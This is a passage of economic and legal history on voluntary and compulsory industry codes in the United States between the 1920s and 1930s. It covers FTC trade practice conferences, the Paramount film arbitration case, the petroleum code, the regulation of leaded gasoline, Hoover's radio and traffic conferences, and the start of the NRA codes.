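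Stove makers appear on both sides of the dispute. Schneiberg and Berk use them as an example of manufacturers whose curiosity about accounting led them to study their own costs more closely. Harris (2012), in *Coping with Competition*, places the industry's accounting in a longer effort to manage competition. Manufacturers first tried open price fixing, which soon failed, and then found more effective methods, including joint regulation with a strong craft union and uniform systems for calculating costs and setting prices. The industry was very unconcentrated and had no dominant firm to lead it. At least for stoves, better accounting is hard to treat as a clean break with price control, since the manufacturers adopted it as part of their system for setting prices.

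## Codes approved by one agency and attacked by another

In the 1920s, an association could ask three federal agencies whether its rules were lawful, but no agency's answer bound the others. The Commerce Department encouraged associations but could not exempt them from the antitrust laws. The Federal Trade Commission approved codes and brought cases over unfair competition. The Justice Department enforced the Sherman Act, under which injured firms could also sue for three times their losses.

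Congress created much of this overlap. As Winerman and Kovacic point out, in 1914 it gave both the Commission and the Justice Department power to enforce the Clayton Act without saying how they should divide the work. It also let the Commission comment on the Department's performance. Neither the Department's leaders at the time nor their successors welcomed the new rival.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

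In February 1922 Hoover sent Attorney General Harry Daugherty a list of common trade association activities, such as teaching uniform cost accounting, setting grades and collecting statistics, and asked which were legal. Daugherty replied that he saw nothing illegal in most of them, provided that members did not use them to raise prices or hold down output. He would not go further, because the legality of a plan depended on how it worked in practice. His reply reassured associations that graded lumber more than those that circulated prices, which still could not be sure whether their effect on prices would make them illegal.

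William Donovan, who ran the Department's antitrust work in the later 1920s, reviewed plans that associations brought to him and told them informally whether he saw grounds for a suit. His advice was more useful than Daugherty's letter because he was commenting on an actual proposal. But the Department could still sue later, as the sugar refiners discovered. After 1929 Hoover's Attorney General, William Mitchell, and Donovan's successor, John Lord O'Brian, narrowed the practice, so businesses got less guidance.

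Asking the Federal Trade Commission instead did not remove the risk of an antitrust suit. Section 5 of the Commission's founding statute, reprinted in its annual report for 1930–31, provides that no order of the Commission, and no court judgment enforcing one, shall relieve anyone of liability under the antitrust acts. Section 11 provides that nothing in the statute alters or repeals those acts. If a formal order, issued after a hearing, could not protect a firm from a Sherman Act suit, approval of a conference resolution could hardly do so, since the statute did not mention conferences.

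Exporters had firmer protection than the industries that came to trade practice conferences, which had no comparable statute. The Webb-Pomerene Act exempted associations formed solely for export from the Sherman Act, and that exemption bound the Justice Department and the courts. It did not cover restraints on trade inside the United States, and if an association ignored the Commission's recommendations, the Commission could refer it to the Attorney General.

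### The film conference of 1927

In October 1927 the Commission convened film producers, distributors and theater owners in New York for most of a week. According to *The motion picture industry* (1933), the Commission was dissatisfied with a defendant's reply to one of its orders and wanted the conference to find a solution to block booking, the practice of leasing films to theaters in groups. The participants discussed almost everything else as well, and the Commission treated their conclusions in several ways.

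| Subject | The Commission's response |
|---|---|
| A uniform contract between distributors and theaters, with arbitration of disputes | Approved in Group I |
| Agreements among distributors to boycott a theater | Approved the rule against them in Group I |
| Story material that studios should avoid | Accepted in Group II as the industry's opinion |
| A ban on supplying films to schools and churches that competed with theaters | Rejected as a restraint of trade |
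| Long delays before smaller theaters could show a film | Took no action, because the vote was sharply divided |
| A policy on block booking | Postponed a decision until it could see the results |

The Commission was therefore looking for antitrust problems. *Harvard business reports* (1930) reprints a trade-press account stressing that the Commission had rejected the ban on school and church showings because the ban was illegal, not because the Commission favored such showings.

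The material on stories came from the studios. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) lists things that members were not to show, including drug trafficking, suggestive nudity and profanity. The International Review of Educational Cinematography (1929) printed a list of subjects to omit as a conference resolution, noting that it had formerly been a producers' resolution. The Commission avoided becoming a film censor by putting this material in Group II.

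The distributors offered a compromise on block booking, the issue that had led to the conference. A theater could refuse up to 10 percent of the films in a block if it paid half price for them, so an owner who leased 50 films could drop five. Spargo, who covered the conference for the trade press, noted that the participants had not put this plan in a resolution, so the Commission could not act if the distributors did not follow it. Block booking was still common in 1933.

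### The standard exhibition contract

The contract resolution had larger consequences. In the case that followed, *United States v. Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation*, Thacher (1929) explained in the trial court's opinion why the industry wanted a common form of contract. The average theater showed nearly 200 features a year, and no distributor released more than 75, so theater owners dealt with 5 to 15 distributors and typically signed 25 to 50 contracts a year. Before 1922, the terms varied so widely that both distributors and theater owners were dissatisfied. They negotiated a common form for 1923 and a new one in 1926.

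The 1927 conference resolved, with only one dissenting vote, that the industry should use a uniform contract. It declared arbitration under the contract a fair trade practice and told a committee to improve the existing contract and arbitration rules. The committee had nine members, but only six could vote, three representing the distributors and three representing independent theater owners.

The Commission approved this resolution on May 25, 1928, and so endorsed a common contract, arbitration and a committee to work out the details. According to Thacher, it did not separately approve the contract and rules that the committee produced, dated May 1, 1928. The Commission presumably knew something about the industry's existing arbitration, since the resolution called for improvements to it. But approving arbitration in general did not amount to approving everything the distributors might do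 to a theater owner who refused to arbitrate.

If a theater owner refused to arbitrate a dispute with one distributor, or lost and did not comply, the arbitration board reported this to the local film board of trade, an association of the distributors' managers. Every member with a contract with that theater then had to demand a deposit of up to $500 on each contract. If the owner did not pay within seven days, the members had to stop supplying films, and after another ten days they could cancel the contracts. An owner with 25 contracts in force might have to find as much as $12,500 because of a dispute over one of them.

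A distributor that refused to arbitrate risked much less. The theater in the dispute could cancel its contracts with that distributor, and the distributor could not bring claims before the board until it complied. But other theaters could keep renting its films.

Many film boards refused to sign new contracts with an owner who had not complied with an award, and stopped only when someone pointed out that the rules did not authorize this. The whole arrangement was hard to reconcile with the Commission's Group I rule against boycotts of theaters, which the same conference had produced.

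### Two courts reject the arbitration system

The Justice Department sued the ten distributors that used the contract, together with their national association and 32 film boards. Thacher ruled against them in October 1929, less than seventeen months after the Commission approved the resolution.

Thacher accepted much of the distributors' defense, finding that the standard contract had promoted competition between them and that trade conditions had greatly improved. But the distributors had achieved this through "irresistible economic force", because no theater could get enough films without them. Many theater owners had taken no part in the negotiations and had to accept the result. Thacher thought that businesses could still adopt a standard contract or agree to arbitrate their own disputes, but that they broke the law when they combined to tell outsiders, "Take what is offered or get nothing".

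In any industry code, a rule that may be harmless when it binds only those who agreed to it can be oppressive when the signers control something that everyone else needs. The Commission's procedure did not handle this well, because it measured how much of an industry had attended a conference, and high attendance by distributors did not protect a theater owner who was absent.

The distributors appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision on November 24, 1930, in *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation et al. v. United States*. Their lawyers had argued that the Commission's approval was evidence that the contract was reasonable. Justice McReynolds, who wrote the opinion, summarized four of the distributors' arguments but did not mention this one.

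McReynolds did answer a related argument, that the contract must be reasonable because the industry had spent six years developing it. He replied that "no length of discussion or experimentation" could make an illegal combination valid. Arbitration might suit the film industry, and the distributors might have meant well, but neither point was a defense. The government also did not have to show that the distributors had stopped competing altogether.

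The Commission had placed the resolution in Group I, but its approval was not enough to save the contract. The opinion does not discuss that approval, so it leaves open whether such approval could ever count as evidence.

The government also argued that the system was unfair in practice, citing the records of one arbitration board that the parties had agreed was typical. Distributors had brought more than 94 percent of the claims and won almost all of them, while theater owners had won only a little over half of theirs. These figures do not prove bias, since many of the distributors' claims may have been simple claims for unpaid bills. But an owner in a small town often could not afford to travel to the hearing, while the distributors had a manager in every city where a board sat.

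On the same day, McReynolds delivered a second opinion, on the distributors' joint credit rules for theaters that changed hands. The trial court had refused to block those rules, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Will Hays, head of the producers' and distributors' association, played down both rulings. Motion Picture News (1930) reported him as saying that the industry had already dropped the arbitration plan and that each distributor would now settle credit terms with each theater. Under the court orders, the distributors' immediate loss was a system they had spent years building. An association considering a similar system would have had good reason to question the value of the Commission's approval.

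### The petroleum marketing code

Oil companies met the Federal Trade Commission in St. Louis on February 11, 1929, with more than 95 percent of the refining industry present or represented. That July the Commission published 21 rules, seven in Group I and fourteen in Group II, which it outlined in its report for 1928–29.

Some of the Group I rules were ordinary bans on lotteries, inducing breach of contract, and selling below cost to injure a competitor. But the first rule called lending or leasing pumps and tanks to filling stations "unsound and uneconomical" and said that companies should end the practice as soon as conditions allowed. This was strange to find in Group I, because in 1923 the Supreme Court had ruled against the Commission, holding that a refiner could lease pumps cheaply to a dealer on condition that the dealer used them only for the refiner's gasoline.

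The oil companies had an understandable complaint. A refiner that stopped lending pumps on its own might lose its dealers, so all of them kept paying for equipment. But a cheap pump is also a kind of discount. If a refiner lends a station a $300 pump and the station sells 30,000 gallons through it, the loan is worth a cent a gallon to the dealer. If every refiner stops lending pumps and none lowers its price, the dealer loses that cent, and motorists may end up paying some of it.

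The Group II rules targeted other ways of giving a discount. Companies were to post their gasoline and kerosene prices at each place they delivered from. They were not to pay rent to a station for the right to install a pump or display a sign, build a driveway or greasing pit for it, or give away oil on its opening day. If the posted price changed, they were not to give refunds on gasoline already delivered.

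Each of these rules might have removed some waste, but together they made it harder for a refiner to compete except by cutting its posted price, which its rivals would see at once. The Commission had not approved any particular price, and it had declined to enforce most of these rules by putting them in Group II. Even so, a company could easily tell its dealers that the government had accepted the industry's code, and few dealers would have asked which group a rule was in.

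The Commission later cut back the petroleum code. Oil companies that had relied on official encouragement fared even worse in 1940, when the Supreme Court ruled against them in the Socony-Vacuum case.

### The revision of 1930 and 1931

The Commission began to doubt individual rules before it reviewed the codes as a whole. In February 1929 it rejected a resolution by paperboard makers on circulating prices, explaining that the law allowed it to receive such a resolution only if it was confined to past transactions. In May it rescinded a rule of the cottonseed-oil mills that it had published the previous October. The rule made it an unfair method of competition to secretly break any of the industry's resolutions, even one in Group II, so a mill could have committed an offense by secretly doing something otherwise lawful.

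Yet the Federal Trade Commission was holding more conferences than ever. By the count in its annual report, it held 57 in the year to June 1930, nearly half of all those since 1919. Six of them, all for branches of the electrical industry, took place on a single day. The Commission had also started to revise some of its earlier rules, according to the same report.

The review soon became general. By June 1931 the Federal Trade Commission had revised the codes of 62 industries. In the first months of the fiscal year it took up 50 of them and changed 42, though it had previously passed them all.

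Its account of the revision gives these totals but not the reason for it. Thacher's ruling of October 1929 is a more likely original cause than the Supreme Court's film decision, which probably came too late because the Commission had begun the work before November 1930. Thacher's ruling showed that the Justice Department would attack an arrangement that had come out of a conference, and could win.

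The cottonseed mills may have been another reason. Late in 1929 the Senate told the Commission to investigate an alleged illegal combination over cottonseed prices, in an industry whose code the Commission had approved less than two years earlier. Hearings began the following June. The code left prices to each mill's judgment, but it also called for a uniform purchase contract and covered commissions, brokerage and other terms of trade.

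The Commission withdrew its approval or acceptance from some rules and suggested many changes to others, including the millwork industry's. Its earlier rejection of the paperboard makers' resolution suggests that rules about sharing prices were especially at risk, though that decision came before the general review.

The Commission sent industries its changes and asked for replies, and it was still considering them when its report for 1930–31 went to press. The amount of paperwork may explain some of that delay, but manufacturers had an obvious grievance. A manufacturer might have attended a conference at the government's invitation, given up a practice because his competitors were doing the same, and then learned that the government no longer accepted the rule. If he kept following it, he could not easily say that he was doing what the government wanted.

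Industries also seem to have lost interest in holding new conferences. The number fell from 57 to 13 in one year. The total was 138 by June 1931, and at the end of 1934 Commissioner March put it at only about 150. The Depression, the compulsory codes of 1933 and the staff's work on the revision explain some of this decline. But businesses had come to conferences partly for reassurance, and after 1930 the Commission could offer much less of it.

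### Hoover's answer as president

The Depression strengthened the demand for a change in the law. In September 1931 Gerald Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate whole industries under government supervision. Kirat and Marty (2020) explain in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* that, unlike the voluntary codes, this plan would make associations immune from antitrust suits and their decisions binding on every company in the industry.

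Hoover rejected Swope's plan. Kirat and Marty call this a paradox, since he had spent the 1920s defending cooperation between firms against unfavorable court rulings. They also think it should not have surprised anyone, because he found the plan's compulsion unacceptable. The second point seems right, since he opposed cartels throughout the 1920s.

In his annual message to Congress in December 1931, Hoover asked for an inquiry into how the antitrust laws were working, especially in industries such as oil and coal that depended on natural resources. But he opposed repeal, saying it would open the way to price fixing and monopoly.

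Hoover, the president who had done most to encourage trade associations, would not exempt them from the Sherman Act. His Justice Department was less willing to review their plans, and the Commission was withdrawing rules it had already approved. An association could still teach cost accounting or agree on honest labels without much risk. But legal protection for an agreement on prices or output required an act of Congress, and Congress did not pass one while Hoover was in office.

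## Voluntary rules for leaded gasoline, radio and road traffic

Trade practice codes mostly protected firms from one another and buyers from false labels. In the same years, federal officials called conferences about hazards to people outside the trade. Leaded gasoline put lead into the air of busy streets, radio stations interfered with one another's broadcasts, and cars killed pedestrians. The federal government had little power to impose rules on any of this, so officials tried to get the interested parties to agree on rules at these conferences.

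### Deaths in the lead plants

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a very small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, the noise an engine makes when its fuel burns too abruptly. Knocking had kept manufacturers from building engines that compressed the fuel more tightly and got more work out of it. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that a penny's worth of the compound treated a gallon of gasoline. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 under the trade name "ethyl," which did not mention lead. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon marketed it through a joint company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, made the compound.

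Some government scientists were worried about leaded gasoline before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust on busy streets. A division director there opposed an investigation, which might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

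The Bureau of Mines, then in the Interior Department and soon to move to Hoover's Commerce Department, agreed to study the exhaust at General Motors' expense. The company's control over the study grew with each contract. In September 1923 the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later the Ethyl corporation gained the right to approve them.

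That October, five of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey. The Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labor group, counted 11 deaths in total. Kovarik counts 19, mostly because he includes more deaths at Deepwater, where a local editor told the *New York Times* that DuPont suppressed such news. The *Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at that plant over two years.

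New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that were reassuring about the risk to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up.

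### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on May 5, 1925, and Cumming held a conference in Washington on May 20. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records him telling participants that no federal law let his agency control shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities could restrict it. But he was "quite certain", from assurances he had received, that compulsion would be unnecessary.

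Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. The companies blamed the deaths on inexperience and careless workers, and argued that they had no practical substitute. Kovarik disputes this second claim. General Motors had been studying alcohol as an antiknock fuel since 1916, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend that Howard privately rated as equal or superior to leaded gasoline. Alcohol may well have cost more than lead, because it had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. The companies could have told the conference that the alternatives were expensive, but they said that none existed.

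Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought a company should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the month before, in which he predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton doubted that even good factory rules would help the public. An employer could monitor one plant, she told the conference, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Most of the public health officials disagreed with them. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a health commissioner banning the fuel.

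Near the end of the conference, New York State's health commissioner proposed that an expert committee study the hazard and that distribution stop until it reported. The company had already suspended sales, but its president, E. W. Webb, objected to being "forced to do something which we would voluntarily do". Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but he did not want the conference to call for it. The delegates gave way, and their final resolution only endorsed "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily.

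Neither version would have legally bound the company, as Cumming reminded the delegates, but the softer one let the company decide when to start selling again. Labor had more success when Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau got the conference to require that the study use only public money and that the committee report to a second public conference with labor represented.

### The study of 252 men

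Cumming appointed seven medical and scientific experts. They had about seven months, which was too short to expose people to the fuel and wait for effects, so they looked for men who had already been exposed. They found them in southwestern Ohio, where leaded gasoline had been in general use the longest and some customers still had supplies. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes five groups of men. The last column of the table below gives the share whose feces contained more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, a sign of how much lead they were taking in.

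| Group | Men | High lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in plants with a known lead-dust hazard | 61 | Over 80% |

To keep examiners' expectations from affecting the results, the Surgeon General's committee (1926) had one doctor record each man's work history and give him a random number. Nobody who examined him afterwards knew which group he belonged to. The men from the lead-dust plants were used to check whether the tests could detect harm from lead. If the tests had found nothing wrong with these men, finding nothing wrong with the drivers would have been weak evidence that the drivers were unharmed.

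Blood tests showed a similar pattern. Lead can make red blood cells look speckled, or "stippled". About 12 percent of the drivers had such cells whichever fuel they used, compared with more than 90 percent of the men from the lead-dust plants. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline seemed to be storing slightly more lead than those who did not, but none had recognizable lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

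This study was careful but small and short. It covered 134 men who drove vehicles fueled with leaded gasoline or handled the fuel, typically for about two years. Even if none of 134 people falls ill, the true rate of illness could be as high as about 2 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or more than 20,000 cases among a million drivers. The subjects were all working adult men, so the study could not show how the exhaust might affect children living beside main roads.

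The committee itself warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and it urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The committee was publicly funded but not fully independent of Ethyl. Kovarik found that its estimate of lead in street air relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead had apparently stayed in the engine.

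### What the handling rules covered

A second public conference unanimously adopted the committee's report. The Public Health Service then drafted regulations and presented them to state health officers in May 1926, for the states to adopt if they chose. The draft was most thorough about the concentrated compound:

- Plants were to test workers' blood regularly, and to take a man off lead work if his stippled cells were increasing, whether or not he had lead poisoning.
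- Plants were to ventilate the work areas, inspect the equipment daily and tell the state each month how many workers had been poisoned.
- Distributors were to mix the compound into gasoline only at main distribution centers, and to use no more than one part in 1,260.
- Filling stations were to post a warning that leaded gasoline was for use as motor fuel only.
- Garages were to have permanent ventilation, though mainly because of carbon monoxide.

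The draft contained no penalties. A state could add them by making the rules law, but otherwise a company that ignored the rules presumably risked little more than bad publicity and another round of bans. The companies also did much of the checking. The distributor, with the Service's advice, was to choose at least 40 mixing workers for regular examinations and send the results to the Surgeon General.

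These rules made sense for plant workers, but the companies had adopted many of the precautions before the rules were written. Robert Kehoe, the physiologist who supervised the men's health at Dayton, told the 1925 conference that the plant had seen about 60 cases of poisoning. Only 18 had occurred since August 1, 1924, after the plant brought in closed machinery, stronger ventilation and medical examinations. DuPont's manager said that one of its plants had made about 1.75 million pounds since July 1924 without a serious illness, after workers had died while it was making the first 400,000.

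These are the companies' own figures, and DuPont's are hard to reconcile with the 300 cases the *Times* reported. If the figures are roughly right, most of the improvement came from better engineering after the early deaths, and the rules of 1926 helped make it permanent. The companies had a strong reason to keep their workers alive, since they had nearly lost the product because of the deaths. The monthly counts of poisonings that the rules called for would be a much better test of whether the rules worked.

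The public got the warning signs and the limit on concentration. The limit of one part in 1,260 was about 3 cubic centimeters per gallon, and the industry seems to have kept to it for more than thirty years. In 1959 a new Surgeon General's committee considered a higher limit. After it reported, the Ethyl Corporation (1959) told its customers they could use up to 4 cubic centimeters. The average at the time was only about 2, so the old limit had probably cost most refiners very little. It also didn't restrict the total amount of lead, so refiners could comply while selling more leaded gasoline every year. By Kovarik's account, 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

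### Company research and the reversal

The government never carried out the long-term study the committee asked for. Kehoe, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and the Ethyl corporation's medical director, argued that the industry should pay for further work under the Public Health Service's supervision. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, describes studies that their laboratory began in 1924 and reported to the company in 1925, 1927 and 1928.

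Kehoe believed that people had always had lead in their bodies, that they could excrete it, and that it did no harm below a certain level. He thought visible symptoms began at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood in adults and 60 in children. He did a great deal of experimental work to support this view, and company funding did not make it wrong. But hardly anyone else was studying the question, so an error in his assumptions could go uncorrected for decades. Even in 1959, the Surgeon General's new committee suggested that the Public Health Service study lead "in collaboration with" the industry, according to an account by the Ethyl Corporation.

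Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, uncovered the error while trying to work out the age of the earth. He was measuring lead in meteorites and found that lead from the modern environment contaminated almost everything he touched. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article beforehand, thought it hopelessly wrong but favored publishing it so that others could demolish it. Later work on polar ice and ocean sediments supported Patterson.

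Patterson had seen that a typical level of lead was not a natural one. The Ohio study also lacked a natural baseline, because its drivers who used unleaded gasoline had lead in their bodies too, from sources the committee could not identify. The comparison could therefore show only whether leaded fuel noticeably increased an exposure that might already have been harmful.

The Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the agency interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Henderson had wanted something close to this 47 years earlier. The EPA ordered a phase-out in November 1973, a court upheld it in 1976, and the agency took what it called the final step in January 1996. A systematic review,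 *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, attributes lost intelligence in children and millions of premature deaths worldwide to leaded gasoline, and states that no level of lead is safe.

A legislature that acted in 1926 would have had the same study and might well have enacted the same limit, so voluntary rules are probably not to blame for all of this. Most of all, the public lacked an independent body with the money and the duty to keep investigating. A statute could have created one, but a statute that only fixed the amount of lead per gallon would have left the country nearly as badly informed.

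### Radio stations and the limits of Hoover's authority

A 1912 law made it a misdemeanor to run a radio transmitter without a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The Federal Judicial Center explains that Congress wrote the law with radiotelegraphy in mind, and that the secretary had too little power under it to turn applicants away once voice and music broadcasting began. Two nearby stations on the same frequency can make each other impossible to hear, so somebody had to decide who broadcast where and when.

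Hoover called a national radio conference every year from 1922 to 1925. The first was small. The Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) lists officials from the Navy and the Post Office among its members, along with outside engineers such as the inventor Edwin Armstrong. By the fourth, in November 1925, attendance had grown to seven hundred, according to W2PA's *Herbert Hoover*, an amateur-radio history. Hoover's department assigned frequencies and hours with advice from the conferences, and stations took turns when there were too few frequencies.

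Hoover's radio rules depended on the stations' consent, because the courts kept reducing what he could order. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license the Intercity Radio Company. According to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the judges relied partly on a Senate committee chairman's statement that the law made licensing compulsory. Hoover still had to find Intercity a wavelength, but he could not use crowding as a reason to keep it off the air. In 1925 his department stopped issuing new licenses anyway, which protected existing stations and meant that a newcomer had to buy one of them out.

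In December 1925 a Zenith Radio Corporation station broke the frequency and time schedule the department had assigned it. The government prosecuted, and in 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled for Zenith. Weeks, a historian of broadcasting, writes that the case "upset all voluntary regulation in the industry". Hoover asked the Attorney General what authority he had left. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*, the Attorney General replied that a licensed station could use practically any frequency, at any hour and at any power.

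Stations that shared a frequency had always had a reason to cheat. Suppose two stations in one city split the evening, and one starts broadcasting all night. The other can go silent, which gives the first station the whole evening, or transmit over it, so that listeners can hear neither. Few stations would try this while they believed the government could punish them. After the ruling they had only each other to fear, and the interference got much worse for listeners, who had bought their sets and had no say in the matter.

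President Coolidge asked Congress for a new law, and the Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission to regulate stations. The breakdown probably did more to hurry Congress than to change its mind. The House had already passed a radio bill on March 15, 1926, before the Zenith decision, according to another page by W2PA, but the Senate committee was slow to act. The House bill drew on proposals from the fourth conference. Broadcasters who kept to their own frequencies had good reason to want a law requiring others to do the same.

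Kirkpatrick objects that this standard account leaves out local and regional regulation and treats federal control as inevitable. This is a good reason not to call the period before 1927 lawless. But local rules could not have replaced the national schedule, because a city could do little about a radio station in the next state.

### Model traffic laws

In December 1924 Hoover opened the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)* reports that two-thirds of the injuries and deaths in motor accidents involved pedestrians, and that most of the pedestrians killed were children or young people. Transportation History's *A First of a Kind Highway Safety Conference Takes Place in Washington* (2021) says Hoover laughed at a proposal to slow motorists down with crossword puzzles. The delegates approved stronger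 licensing requirements for new drivers and stricter enforcement of traffic laws.

In the newspaper article *Uniform Traffic Rules for United States Highways Is Great Need*, Hoover argued that the states had to pass uniform laws to check the loss of life. He did not expect drivers to regulate themselves. He wrote that three people in a township had not needed traffic rules to keep their elbows out of each other's way. He had used the same picture of crowding in his 1924 speech on business, but there it led him to prefer voluntary standards to legislation. The difference makes sense because no trade association spoke for all of the millions of motorists, and reckless drivers did not risk losing customers.

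A second conference, in March 1926, approved a Uniform Vehicle Code. Roads & Bridges' *Not Having Impact* describes it as a collection of the best features of existing state laws on registering vehicles, recording who owned them, licensing drivers and driving on the highway. It was a model law, which had no force until a legislature enacted it. The Utah Highway Patrol's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highway* adds that the American Bar Association helped draft the code, that the Secretary of Commerce urged every state to adopt it, and that Utah passed its version of the traffic act in 1931.

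Business groups supported the plan. In 1927 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called on state legislatures to make their traffic laws uniform and on local authorities to enforce them vigorously. But in a 1926 resolution, reprinted in its publication *The National Chamber of Commerce*, it opposed compulsory car insurance, which would have charged car owners for the risk of accidents. It saw no reason to think that insurance would reduce accidents. The Chamber may have been right, but insurance would also have paid the people whom drivers injured.

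Nobody could say precisely how many lives the new laws saved. Twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data, so they had no reliable earlier figures for comparison. A committee of the second conference also found the causes of accidents much harder to determine than it had expected, and concluded that the problem needed a permanent national research organization. In 1927 the Highway Research Board set up a committee for this purpose. The gasoline experts had asked for something similar the year before but did not get it.

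### Why the outcomes differed

| | Leaded gasoline | Radio | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | The Public Health Service, after an expert committee's study | Hoover's department, with advice from conferences | Conferences of officials and national organizations |
| Who checked | Mostly the companies' own doctors | The Commerce Department | State and local police |
| What a violator faced | No penalty in the proposed rules | Prosecution, until the courts ruled it out in 1926 | Penalties under state law |
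| What followed | The rules lasted until federal limits in the 1970s | Congress replaced them in 1927 | States enacted them |

The voluntary rules lasted longest for leaded gasoline, where they protected the public least. They lasted partly because nobody could see them failing. When the radio rules failed, listeners heard interference the same evening and stations lost their audience. Car accidents had witnesses, and anyone with a ticket could check whether a film followed the studios' list of subjects to avoid. But a parent whose child was slow to learn had no way to connect this with lead from the traffic outside, and so had no reason to complain to a legislator.

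Voluntary rules also need enforcement when they cost firms money. A radio station that gave up half its evening lost far more money than a refiner that stayed under a limit it seldom reached. The radio schedule therefore collapsed, which led to the creation of a regulator. The gasoline limit looked like a success because it held for decades.

The traffic code and the gasoline rules had more in common than their results suggest, since experts drafted both for the states to enact. But a speed limit or a driving test directly reduces the danger to pedestrians, whereas cars would still have emitted lead in a state that enacted and strictly enforced every gasoline rule.

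## Compulsory codes under the National Recovery Administration

Hoover had refused to exempt trade associations from the Sherman Act. Franklin Roosevelt exempted them through the National Industrial Recovery Act, which he signed on June 16, 1933, about three months after succeeding Hoover. Industries still drafted their own codes, but the codes now bound every firm, including those that had opposed them. Kirat and Marty see the Act as a continuation of the plan Swope of General Electric proposed in 1931.

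The courts had also become more tolerant of cooperation. *Competition Policy and the Great Depression* argues that looser antitrust standards on collusion in the late 1920s and early 1930s helped lead to the Act. In March 1933, for example, the Supreme Court let 137 Appalachian coal producers sell through a single agency.

### How a code became law

Under the *National Industrial Recovery Act*, one or more trade associations could apply to the president for a code. He could approve it only if he found that the applicants truly represented the industry, did not unfairly restrict their membership, and had not designed the code to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. Suppliers and customers affected by the code had a right to be heard before he approved it. The president could attach conditions to a code, and he could impose one on an industry that had serious abuses and no code of its own.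 Roosevelt gave the work to a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), under Hugh Johnson, who had served with the War Industries Board.

| | Trade practice conference | Recovery code |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the rules | Federal Trade Commission | The president |
| Which rules were enforceable | Those that restated existing law | All of them |
| Penalty for a first violation | An order to stop | A fine of up to $500 for each day |
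| Protection from antitrust suits | None | Exemption for conduct that complied with the code |
| Wages and hours | Not required | Required |

Any breach of an approved code now counted as an unfair method of competition, even if the practice had been lawful before. Under a code that banned misbranding, a mill that sold pine doors as oak could owe up to $500 for each day it did so, rather than just having to stop.

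The exemption was to last as long as the Act, which Congress limited to two years, and for sixty days afterwards. Congress also barred codes from permitting "monopolies or monopolistic practices", which was hard to reconcile with suspending the antitrust laws.

### What the industries wrote

*An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein 2008) counts 765 codes, including supplementary ones. By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming (Cole and Ohanian 2004, *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*).

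Many of the rules could have come from a trade practice conference. The handkerchief makers' code defined which hems a firm could call "Hand Rolled". The ice industry's code banned enticing away a competitor's employees, as the waxed-paper and gypsum codes had. Many of the people were the same too, since industry executives generally ran the "code authorities" that supervised the codes. David Mason, the executive officer of the lumber industry's code authority, had managed a western lumber association.

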